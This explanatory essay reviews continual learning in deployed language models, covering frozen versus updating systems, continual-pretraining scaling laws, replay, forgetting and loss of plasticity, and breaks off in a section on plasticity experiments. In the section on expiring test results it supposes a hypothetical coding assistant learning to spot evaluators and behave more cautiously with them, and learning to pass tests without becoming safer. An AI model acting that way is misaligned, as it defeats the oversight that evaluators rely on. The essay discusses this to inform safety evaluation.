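# Continual learning after deployment and the science of models trained once and then frozen

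## What it means to freeze a model, and what changes when learning continues

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. For most current products, training stops before the public gets access, and the model is then frozen, meaning its weights stay the same until the developer releases another version. Continual learning is the attempt to build systems that keep learning while people use them. Most research on how neural networks learn covers single training runs that end in one fixed set of weights, and it is an open question how much of that research applies to systems whose training doesn't end.

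### How developers make and release a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides the development of these systems into stages, from data collection to updates after release. Pretraining takes the most computing power. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the text that came next and measures the error, called the loss. For a single piece of text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct continuation. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one hundredth.

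The program averages the loss over a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower it, and moves them all slightly. In symbols, one step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the average loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Developers usually reduce η towards the end of a run. This practice, called annealing, lowers the loss further, so a half-finished run tends to look worse than it is. Along the way the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, the last of which is the endpoint of the run.

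Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use. One part of post-training is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen body of data. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can leave them fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Another part is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as the answer to a sum. Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the results meet their specifications. Evaluation covers benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer then joins the model to an interface, filters and tools, and releases the resulting system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is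 a system that uses it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, follows this routine. Anthropic took snapshots of the model at various points in training. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the card come from the final snapshots. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced the next version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The models improve in numbered steps, with a round of testing before each.

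### What freezing lets researchers assume

Research on training and testing relies on four assumptions that are reasonable when the model is frozen. The simplest is that training ends. Researchers can take the final model as the thing to explain and ask when during training a given ability appeared. A system that keeps learning has only a current state, so researchers need another point of comparison. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the further training of an already capable, instruction-tuned model, uses the starting checkpoint, so evaluation has to establish both what has changed since then and what the final model can do. That works well for one programme of further training, but for a system on its thousandth update it is less obvious which earlier state to use as the reference.

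Researchers also assume that the test data stay representative. In the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan explains that standard machine learning draws training and test examples from one shuffled pool. A score on the test examples then estimates performance in use. That estimate becomes less reliable when the kind of data changes, which researchers call distribution shift. Freezing a model gives weak protection against this, because the world keeps changing. For example, the knowledge of Claude Fable 5.1 stops in June 2026, so it doesn't include a programming library that came out that August. But a system that learns from use changes too, while a frozen model does not, so tests chosen at release may miss what the system has learned since.

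Another assumption is that the model tested is the model used. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what accumulates around a compressed model file once people depend on it: a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests, and often an external sign-off. Each applies to a particular set of weights. The paper ranks the loss of this certification above the computing required as the main drawback of learning in deployment. But freezing the weights does not fully ensure that the tested and deployed models match, because the "model" has to include what surrounds the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights but have different safeguards. When Anthropic tested the model inside its own chat product, the safety instructions that the product places before each conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

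The remaining assumption is that the training data do not depend on the model's own deployed behaviour. Developers collect pretraining text before the model exists, so nothing it later tells a user can alter what it learned from that text. Reinforcement learning does use on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version in training, but it does so before release and on exercises that the developer picked. Feedback on one version can also be used to train the next, but this happens once per release, and people inspect the result before it happens again. In a system that learns as it works, an answer affects what the user types next, which affects the next update and therefore the next answer. Chan uses the term auto-induced distribution shift for changes in the data that the learner itself causes.

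### Four levels of adaptation and one coding assistant

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by where adaptation takes place and how long it lasts. It defines a session as everything that happens within one context window (the text a model can draw on while it answers) and a turn as one exchange within a session. After turn t of session s, the system has an internal state z_{s,t}, which may include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, the weights and other settings. An update rule then produces the next state from the input x, the output y and any feedback r from the environment, such as a correction or a failed test.

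The system draws its answer to an input x from p(· | z_{s,t}, x), the probability distribution over all possible outputs given its state z_{s,t} and the input. If z changes between Monday and Friday, the same question can have a different distribution of answers on Friday.

The levels are easier to tell apart with an example, the imaginary coding assistant CodeBot. It comes from *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay that Fazl Barez wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Suppose CodeBot comes out in January, and one customer's programmers require all database queries to go through an in-house wrapper. On the first day, CodeBot writes a direct query, and a programmer corrects it.

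In the **frozen** case, z_{s,t} = z_{0,0} for every turn and session. The correction has no effect even on the next question in the same conversation, and CodeBot writes the direct query exactly as often in July as it did in January. This condition is stricter than frozen weights. Hardly any chat products meet it, because they pass earlier turns back to the model.

**In-context learning (CL1).** The correction stays in the context window, so CodeBot uses the wrapper for the rest of the session. The next session starts from the January state, so a programmer who opens a new session every morning for six months has to repeat the correction each time.

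In **storage-based learning (CL2)**, CodeBot writes a note about the wrapper to a file outside the model and reads it in later sessions. By July the file holds hundreds of notes, and a few are wrong because the team dropped some of its rules in May. The weights haven't changed since January, so if someone empties the file, the assistant behaves as it did then.

In **parameter-based learning (CL3)**, accepted and rejected suggestions change the model's weights. In July CodeBot uses the wrapper without relying on a note, and no file shows why. The updates that taught it the rule may also have changed how it writes tests or how readily it explains a security flaw.

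Real products can combine the levels, and a CL3 assistant would almost certainly keep its context window and its notes. CL3 also covers more than weight updates, since Pacchiardi and colleagues include changes to an agent's architecture. For both storage and parameters, the developer must choose between separate learning for each customer and one shared pool. The CodeBots of two firms diverge from the day of release if they learn separately, whereas a shared pool means that a bank's corrections can alter the assistant that a hospital uses.

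A state that contains billions of weights is impractical to test directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by a much smaller behavioural profile, b_{s,t}, of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses). The profile excludes particular facts, tools and permissions. The house rule about the wrapper is one such fact, while a growing readiness to write exploit code is a change in propensity. Some cases will be hard to classify. A stored note that the user works in security is a fact, but it could make the system less likely to refuse many kinds of request.

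### Whether stored memory counts

Barez would not call the CL2 version of CodeBot a continual learner, because he defines continual learning as a change to the weights. An assistant that recalls a name or reads an uploaded file is, on his definition, looking something up. He draws this distinction because an operator can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but removing harmful patterns from the weights requires altering the parameters with great precision, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which continual learning typically means that a model's parameters evolve.

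Pacchiardi and colleagues count all three adaptive levels, including memory. So does *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark that tests both plain in-context learning and dedicated memory systems. Its tasks share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, that a system can discover only if it carries information from one task to the next. If the question is whether a system improves with experience, there is no good reason to exclude memory in advance.

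Barez also co-wrote the Pacchiardi paper, so the disagreement is unlikely to be deep. Both texts exclude the occasional new version that a developer trains and ships on purpose. Which definition is more useful depends on the question. If someone wants to know whether a January test still describes the July assistant, any lasting change matters, wherever it is stored. Weights matter for deciding whether findings about training carry over, because writing to a notes file produces no loss curve. The argument from deletion is good but covers less than it seems to. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that stored content biases what a system retrieves later and can reinforce itself, so removing one bad note may leave others that the system wrote under its influence.

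We need both a broad term and a narrow one. Deployment-time learning is any lasting change that a system makes in response to its use, whether in weights, adapters or stored memory. A weight update is a change to the model's own parameters. CodeBot with a notes file has deployment-time learning but no weight updates, so its model is still frozen.

### Forgetting old things and failing to learn new ones

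Updating a model's weights can cause two problems that are easy to confuse. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when training on something new changes the weights that held them. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the model's ability to learn new things. Chan lists them as separate problems, and detecting them requires different measurements.

When a model trains on a series of tasks, its score on task j just after training on task k can be written a(k, j). Forgetting of task j is the drop from a(j, j) to a(k, j) at some later k. Loss of plasticity shows up in a(k, k), the score on each new task just after training on it. If that score falls as k grows, while a fresh network given the same training does as well on the late tasks as on the early ones, the older network has become worse at learning. For a large pretrained model, the release checkpoint is a fairer comparison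 than a fresh network, because pretraining gives such a large advantage.

For CodeBot, forgetting would mean that six months of updates on one programming language had made it worse at another. Loss of plasticity would mean that in July it needed five thousand examples to learn a library it could have learned from a thousand in January. A network can have either problem without the other. In the extreme case, freezing the weights prevents forgetting but also prevents any further learning.

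Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting still is. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* gives it as the reason current language models are largely static. Chan considers it less of a problem than it was, because large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks, adapters leave the original weights alone, and developers can use replay, which mixes old training data into the new. But Chan grants that adapters mostly solve the problem for a single step, and a system in use for months takes many steps.

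### Why a test result can expire

Barez's argument centres on how forgetting affects safety. CodeBot's trained refusal of malware requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned, so updates that can overwrite an old skill can also overwrite that refusal.

In his argument, a government institute receives model M from a developer, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases M. The report is useful because people use the same model that the institute tested. If M learns in deployment, people will instead use M′, then M″, and so on, and the report describes none of these. He imagines three ways this could happen to CodeBot over six months without anyone intending harm. It might learn about exploits from security researchers' legitimate questions. It might find that users who push back against a refusal are usually honest, and so refuse less and less. Or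 it might come to recognise the formal, probing style of evaluators and behave more cautiously with them than with anyone else.

Barez argues that more testing may not fix this, because a model that learns from all its interactions also learns from its tests, and may get better at passing them without getting any safer. Other records become outdated along with the report. A version name no longer identifies a single set of weights. After an accident, investigators would have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both caused it.

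This argument about what a test result can guarantee is sound, but it is much less informative about how long the guarantee lasts. Barez writes that an evaluation of a continually learning model has a half-life, but he doesn't measure one, and his CodeBot example is hypothetical. An evaluation might stay accurate for years if the updates are small and narrow, or for only a few hours if they are large or broad. In January 2026, he also judged continual learning at scale to be some way off for frontier models, though a few products already update weights from their users' feedback.

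Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, first given at a 2025 conference on lifelong learning, reaches a similar conclusion from the developer's side. According to its abstract, many existing techniques assume "a single static base model". Two examples are model cards, which document a model's test results and limits, and post-training by reinforcement learning, which gives a model much of its desirable behaviour. Developers do both before release, and both cost too much to repeat continually.

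In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute, producing 720,000 new sets of weights a day. By comparison, Anthropic managed two tested releases ten weeks apart. Chan suggests that continual learning would avoid much of the problem if it were "solved" in a way that held core values steady while other knowledge changed. Most proposals for testing and limiting such systems have not yet been implemented.

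*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues against keeping deployed models frozen. It acknowledges that a fixed policy (in reinforcement learning, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) can be tested exhaustively and its failures catalogued before anyone relies on it. But as the world changes, the policy either degrades or needs people to step in, which carries its own risks. Language models can't be tested this thoroughly because, as Barez notes, nobody can test every prompt. Changes in the world still affect them, so a frozen CodeBot's evaluation also goes out of date. For example, code that followed the security guidelines in January may break them by July.

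Because the frozen CodeBot's weights stay the same, a tester can rerun the January tests in July, add new ones, and attribute any new failure to changes in the world or to the new questions. If CodeBot keeps updating its weights, a new failure could also come from changes in the model, and the tester can't compare it with the January version unless somebody saved a checkpoint.

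## Loss curves in continual pretraining

The loss is the easiest to predict of everything researchers record while a model trains. In a single run on one kind of text, it falls along such a regular curve that a few short runs can forecast a long one. The formulas for these curves, called scaling laws, usually assume that the kind of data stays the same throughout training. Continual pretraining breaks that assumption by training an already pretrained model further on a large new body of text. Scaling laws mostly still work in this setting, but only with extra terms. If they had failed, there would be little reason to expect them to work for a deployed assistant that learns from its users, because continual pretraining is a milder case in which a developer picks the new text and decides when to stop.

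### The law for a single run

The basic form of a loss curve is a power law, L = L0 + A·D^−α, where D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text and L0 is the loss that no amount of data would remove. Researchers find A and α by fitting the formula to measured losses. If α were 0.5, four times as much text would halve the part of the loss above L0. The formula predicts the loss at the end of a run but not the loss partway through, because that also depends on the learning rate.

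Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, replaced D with two quantities that anyone can calculate from the planned learning rates:

L(t) = L0 + A·S1^−α − C·S2

The forward area S1 is the sum of the learning rates at every step up to step t, so it measures how much training has taken place. The annealing area S2 measures how far the learning rate has fallen and how long ago, and is zero if the rate never changes. A single reduction of size δ adds δ to S2 at the step where it happens, 0.999δ at the next, 0.999²δ at the one after, and so on towards a total of 1,000δ. About 63% of that total arrives within a thousand steps, so in this law annealing lowers the loss with a delay.

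After fitting their formula's constants to one or two loss curves, Tissue and Wang could predict the loss at any step under other learning-rate schedules. But the constants are specific to one dataset, and the formula doesn't account for a second.

### Adding a change of data

In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) extended the law to runs whose data change. They pretrained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, and then switched to Knowledge-Pile, a collection of more specialised text. After the switch, the loss on held-out text fell for Knowledge-Pile and rose for FineWeb.

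For comparison, they trained one model on FineWeb for the whole run and another on Knowledge-Pile from the beginning, with the same learning rates. When a model switches from FineWeb to Knowledge-Pile, its loss starts on the FineWeb model's curve and moves towards the Knowledge-Pile model's curve. This let them split the prediction into the loss the model would have had without the switch and the change in loss caused by the new data.

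The single-run law covers the unchanged case. The areas from before and after the switch simply add:

L_base = L0 + A·(S1_old + S1_new)^−α − C·(S2_old + S2_new)

To find the shape of the gap, Wang and colleagues held the learning rate constant, which sets the annealing areas to zero, and switched datasets at several different points in pretraining. The gap grew quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and a power law described it better than an exponential curve did. With other schedules, they found that a smaller forward area after the switch produced a smaller gap. They therefore measured the time since the switch by forward area instead of by steps:

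ΔL = B·(1 − (1 + E·S1_new)^−β)

The gap approaches B in the long run, and E and β set how soon it opens and how gradually it levels off. B is positive for the loss on the old data and negative for the loss on the new data, where the gap is an improvement.

With the invented values B = 0.5, E = 1 and β = 0.5, the gap is 0 at the moment of the switch, when S1_new is 0. When S1_new reaches 3, the bracket (1 + 3)^−0.5 equals 0.5 and the gap is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. When S1_new reaches 15, the bracket equals 0.25 and the gap is 0.375. The switch can add at most 0.5 to the old loss, so the first 3 units of new training cause half of the maximum increase and the next 12 cause another quarter.

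The full law is the sum of the two parts:

L = L0 + A·(S1_old + S1_new)^−α − C1·S2_old − C2·S2_new + B·(1 − (1 + E·S1_new)^−β)

The formula now has two annealing coefficients, C1 and C2, because lowering the learning rate while training on one kind of text does not reduce the loss on another kind equally. It accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the old-data loss and 99.9% in the new-data loss. It also predicted curves under schedules that Wang and colleagues had left out of the fit, and it still worked when batch size and sequence length changed. They also applied it to Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from Meta whose pretraining data are unpublished, using public web text as a stand-in for the old data.

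### How much the starting model matters

In these experiments the gap was the same wherever in pretraining the switch took place, and it hardly differed between models of 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters. If this holds generally, a developer could measure the effect of a new dataset once, on a small model, and reuse the result. It would also mean that loss rises proportionally more in a large model, which starts from a lower loss and rises by the same amount. Wang and colleagues warn that their models are well below the size of mainstream ones, so extending the result to larger models is conjecture.

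Other researchers disagree about how a model's earlier training affects continual pretraining. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) fitted a scaling law to over 450 runs and needed an interaction term between the two stages, since long first-stage training makes each later token less useful. The law of Wang and colleagues captures some of this effect, because its base loss flattens as S1_old grows, but its shift term does not depend on the model's earlier training.

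Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*. They continued training models on longer documents to improve their use of distant context. Using 109 combinations of model size and training length, they fitted a law with separate power-law terms for model size, first-stage tokens and second-stage tokens. The law predicted the results for model sizes left out of the fit with an average error below 2%, and versions with interaction terms did no better. But one fitted constant was negative, so the law would eventually predict a loss below zero, and Qiao and colleagues treat it as valid only over the range they tested. The tasks also differ, since Liew and Kato moved models from web text to code and mathematics, while Qiao and colleagues mainly changed the length of the documents. I would not treat independence from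 the starting checkpoint as settled, especially for a model that has been updated for years.

Wang and colleagues found that models annealed less during pretraining ended with a lower loss on new data when training continued, whether or not the learning rate was first raised again. They measured annealing by a checkpoint's loss potential, which is its final learning rate in pretraining divided by the peak rate. Loss potential is 0 if the rate fell to zero and 1 if it ended at the peak. Annealing gives a one-time reduction in loss, and it usually lowers loss on the new data more if developers save it for the new phase. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers of open models release a less annealed version for others to adapt.

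*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a similar case for the fine-tuning stage. This advice creates a tradeoff for a developer who wants to release a model and also keep training it, because the checkpoint that performs best now is not the one that learns best from further training. One workaround is to anneal a copy for users and continue training from the original.

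The annealing term needs to be refitted for each setting. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the gain from annealing depends on model size, the amount of data, the learning rate and the batch size, with larger models gaining more, so no fixed correction will work for checkpoints saved before annealing. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reuses the annealing area for models that are further trained on captioned images. It reports that the gain from annealing depends on the data mixture and that annealing in the original pretraining had a negligible effect. The second finding fits poorly with a large role for loss potential.

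### When the old loss cannot come back

The loss on the old data usually rises after a switch to new data. A model trained from scratch on only the new text, indefinitely, would settle at some loss on the old text, because the two kinds of text have a lot in common. By the law of Wang and colleagues, the switched model's loss on the old data moves towards that same value. If the loss was above that value at the switch, it rises at first, then falls, and may end up lower than it began. Wang and colleagues call the number of steps needed to return to the starting loss the turning length. If the loss was already below that value, the model has passed what they call the critical point, and no amount of further training on the new data will return the loss to its starting level.

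Models that are well trained or that move to very different text are more likely to be past this point. Legal documents, for example, produced a sharper gap than Knowledge-Pile did. However, the result concerns training on new data alone, which developers rarely do because they know about replay.

### Replay and re-warming

The standard recipe predates these laws. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) started from a model whose learning rate had already fallen to a small value. They raised the rate again (re-warming), lowered it over the new run (re-decaying), and mixed in some old data (replay). A 405-million-parameter model trained this way matched one trained from scratch on all the data together, with 5% replay for a move between two English datasets and 25% for a move from English to German. The English-to-English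 result also held for a 10-billion-parameter model. The baseline was demanding, but most of the tests involved a single change of data.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that a small amount of replay also worked in a different setting. Pre-pretraining is a short phase of training on artificial data before ordinary text. Models forgot the artificial data as soon as the phase ended. Spreading the same amount of it over the whole run, as 5% of every batch, prevented the forgetting without using more compute.

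Wang and colleagues account for replay in their law by multiplying the shift on the old data by 1 − e^(−a·r), where r is the share of new text and the fitted value of a is 3.238. If the formula is right, filling half of every batch with old text shrinks the shift by only about a sixth, and 5% replay shrinks it by less than 1%. This is hard to reconcile with the success of 5% replay elsewhere, so the exponential is probably the least reliable part of the law. Differences in the datasets and the measures of forgetting may explain some of the discrepancy. A smooth curve fitted to a handful of replay ratios may also fail to capture a sharp benefit from the first few percent.

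Results from released models are encouraging. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low-to-moderate forgetting after continual pretraining on a specialised domain. Larger models forgot only slightly less.

### A hundred and thirteen updates in a row

Experiments with only one or two changes of data poorly approximate a system that never stops learning. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) has the longest carefully measured chain of updates. It trained models on 114 successive releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024, one release at a time. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first release. The rest of its token budget was split equally among the other 113, about 3 billion tokens each in the larger runs. Over 150 experiments compared learning-rate schedules, amounts of replay, and penalties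 for large changes to the weights or outputs.

Li and colleagues compared continual pretraining with a series of seven models, each trained from scratch on all the data so far, at intervals of roughly two years. They scored every model by how much its loss exceeded that of the last of the seven, which had data up to July 2024. They averaged this difference over months the model had trained on earlier to measure forgetting, and over the month it had just trained on to measure learning.

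Without replay, the models that learned new data best also forgot the most old data. A 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate was re-warmed and annealed every month scored −0.011 on the current month, slightly better than the reference, but 0.082 on past months. Using half of each month's training budget for old data, and lowering the peak learning rate over the years, brought the score on past months down to −0.002. With these changes, the model scored 0.016 on the current month, compared with 0.037 for the retrained series. The continual run used 440 billion tokens in total, and the seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many.

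"Near parity" is therefore a fair description of the result, but the comparison favours continual training in two ways. The retrained models are up to two years out of date when Li and colleagues test them on the current month. The last of them also trained on only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual model had seen by then. When the continual model was limited to the same total, its score on past months was 0.025, clearly behind. So the savings come from reusing one model instead of training seven from scratch, and a developer who needs a single good model once would still do better to train it from scratch.

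The best amount of replay depended on the subject. The table compares scores on past months for the 3-billion-parameter models trained on 440 billion tokens with those for the retrained series. Lower scores are better. In the equal-shares version, every month seen so far gets the same number of tokens.

| Test text | No replay | Half old data | Equal shares | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
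| General web pages | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Mathematics questions (StackExchange) | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.106 | 0.035 |

Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a programming library from 1995 that appears often in the older crawls. It hurt with Stack Overflow and with PyTorch, a library released in 2016. Much of the replayed programming data predates PyTorch, so it takes up room in training without teaching the model anything useful about that library. A single replay setting would help an assistant like CodeBot keep its knowledge of old libraries but make it worse at learning new ones. Li and colleagues suggest adaptive replay ratios as future work.

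Some rules from shorter experiments did not hold over the longer chain of updates. Earlier work on updating image models had recommended giving every period an equal share of the training budget. With 114 periods, this leaves less than 1% of the last month's budget for new text, and learning suffers. Ibrahim and colleagues had advised re-warming the learning rate to roughly its original peak, but the best fixed peak for the monthly updates was one-thirtieth of that used in the initial pretraining, probably because the rounds were smaller and more frequent. Model size mattered little, as Wang and colleagues would predict. Without replay, moving from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters improved the score on past months only from 0.079 to 0.072.

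Successive web crawls also contain much accidental replay. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in the crawls were new. Five of the six models improved on questions about events before the cutoff as well as after it, and their average scores on thirteen general benchmarks barely changed. Öncel and colleagues argue that catastrophic forgetting occurs when data streams don't overlap, and that real web updates do overlap. That seems right for web pages, but a system that trains on a single company's corrections would have no such overlap unless somebody added it.

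### Choosing a learning rate when training has no end

Many learning-rate schedules depend on a stopping point set in advance, so they don't suit open-ended runs. The developers of the *Thomson* models chose a peak rate from short pilot runs and then lowered it in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, so they could extend the run without redesigning the schedule. Power laws fitted their loss curves at both model sizes. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed schedules that hold a high constant rate across datasets and anneal only when someone wants a finished model.

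A constant learning rate leaves the loss high and noisy, which makes the model hard to judge during training. Qiao and colleagues address this with little extra compute. They average the weights of the four most recent checkpoints, test the averaged model, and continue training from the latest unaveraged one. The averaged models closely matched separate runs that had been properly annealed. With this method, their scaling law predicted the progress of a 1.22-billion-parameter model over about 100 billion tokens of further training. For a system without a final checkpoint, being able to evaluate the model without stopping training could be more useful than the scaling law itself.

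The remaining difficulty is picking the rate for a checkpoint that someone else trained, or that has already had many updates. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, reduce the checkpoint's history to a single number. They train small models on the new data with different learning rates and batch sizes, note which settings reach each loss most cheaply, and fit a law for how loss falls with computing, L(C) = L0 + α·C^−γ. Next they measure the checkpoint's loss on the new data, L_init, and run the law backwards:

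C_pre = (α / (L_init − L0))^(1/γ)

C_pre is the amount of computing that training from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. Adding the computing planned for the new run gives the total used to choose the best learning rate and batch size. As this total grows, the recommended learning rate falls and the recommended batch size rises.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the method's recommended learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, and training at that rate gave an average benchmark score of 51.3. A rate ten times higher gave 47.6, and a slightly lower one gave 51.0. The search used 92% less compute than trying nine settings on the full-size model would have. Ignoring the checkpoint's history gave 50.4, and using its real pretraining budget instead of C_pre gave 51.1. Apart from the drop at the highest rate, these differences are so small that I would not draw strong conclusions from them.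 The evidence supports using the method to avoid a bad setting with little compute more than it supports using it to find the best one.

One number may also be too little to describe a checkpoint. The 8-billion-parameter model had trained on 6 trillion tokens, yet its C_pre came out at a third of the compute used to train it on another 55 billion, most of them ordinary web text. C_pre therefore seems to be a calibration setting rather than a literal measure of past training. An annealed checkpoint can also have the same loss as a less annealed one that has trained for longer. Zhou and colleagues' method would then give both the same C_pre, but the work on loss potential predicts that they would adapt differently. A direct test of which account is right would be easy to run.

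The best settings also depend on the goal. Öncel and colleagues tried nine learning rates on a small Gemma model from Google. Recall of dated facts peaked near 3 × 10⁻⁵ and had dropped sharply by 3 × 10⁻⁴, where general benchmark scores were still improving. Wang and colleagues weight the old and new losses and solve for the settings that minimise the total, but someone still has to choose the weights.

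### What the laws leave untested

Loss is an average over a large amount of text, so it can improve steadily while a model gains and loses particular facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on individual facts throughout continual pretraining. The loss fell throughout, but the models gained facts and lost them again, and their general skills declined from early on. Similar turnover occurred even in the good results of Öncel and colleagues. One of their models, OLMo2-7B, corrected its answers to 26% of the true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, but newly got 9.3% of them wrong. Across 191 measurements, each additional answer gained came with about 0.6 lost.

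Within that limit, a fair amount of the single-run science carries over. Loss still follows power laws after a change of data, forward area is a good measure of the amount of training, and short or small runs can forecast longer or larger ones. Annealing also lowers the loss, though researchers have to refit the coefficients. The loss formula also needs one term for the change of data and another for replay. Recipes for the learning rate and the share of old data have carried over less well, since both changed when models went through more successive updates.

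The biggest gap is in long chains of datasets. The law of Wang and colleagues describes one switch between two datasets, and adding another shift term for each new dataset cannot work for long. With the invented numbers from earlier, a hundred switches that each added 0.25 would raise the old loss by 25, while a model that guesses blindly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.5. Later shifts must therefore overlap with earlier ones or partly undo them, and the law has no term for either. Li and colleagues ran a long chain, but to compare methods rather than to fit a law. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) looks at individual concepts instead of loss, and its check for longer training adds two stages to the original two, on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. The main trends held, but the check covered only four stages in total.

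A CodeBot that updated its weights every night would pass 113 updates in under four months. Its data would come from a few thousand programmers instead of the whole web. That data could change within a week if a customer rewrote its house rules, and some of it would be responses to CodeBot's own output. Nobody has shown that the loss curves of such a system are unpredictable, but the existing laws give no strong reason to think they could predict those curves.

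## Whether models lose the ability to learn

A loss curve shows how well a model predicts text, but not how quickly it would learn something new. To measure that, researchers pause training at intervals and train a copy of the model on a task that appears nowhere in the main training data. They record how fast the copy learns, then delete it and resume training the original, so the test doesn't become part of the training. The task is the same every time, so if later copies learn more slowly, the cause is a change in the model, not in the task's difficulty.

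By this measure, small language models lose a little of their ability to learn. The loss begins late, and later still in larger models. Older kinds of network did much worse.

### The evidence from older networks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied image-recognition networks and simulated robots. For images, they built a long series of equally hard tasks so they could compare scores directly, without a separate test task. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 images, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to a new pair.

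On early tasks the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values. Changing the learning rate affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it. In another experiment, an 18-layer network started with five classes of images and received five more at a time. It initially beat networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but it began to lose plasticity after 40 classes, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs.

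The robot experiments are closer to deployment, because a robot's own behaviour affects the data it learns from. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using a standard reinforcement-learning method that developers also use on language models. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot did worse and worse after the first change. When the friction stayed constant, its performance still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and by 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

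Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training with one extra operation. The program keeps a running score u for each hidden unit, one of the neuron-like components inside the network:

u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and w_out the weights on its connections to the next layer. A unit with a low score contributes little to that layer. From time to time the program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect on the output until training changes its outgoing weights. Its score also starts at zero, so the program does not reset it again for a fixed number of steps.

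In the experiment with 100 classes, resetting about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 steps was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. A penalty on large weights is another fix, and it kept the networks learning through at least 5,000 of the two-object tasks.

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues thought a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive, because a single training run costs millions of dollars. Two years later, one of them led a study of small language models.

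### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight GPT-style models at the AI company Zyphra. The models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in that order, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. Each cycle took 40 billion tokens, and the runs lasted up to 48 cycles, or 1.9 trillion tokens.

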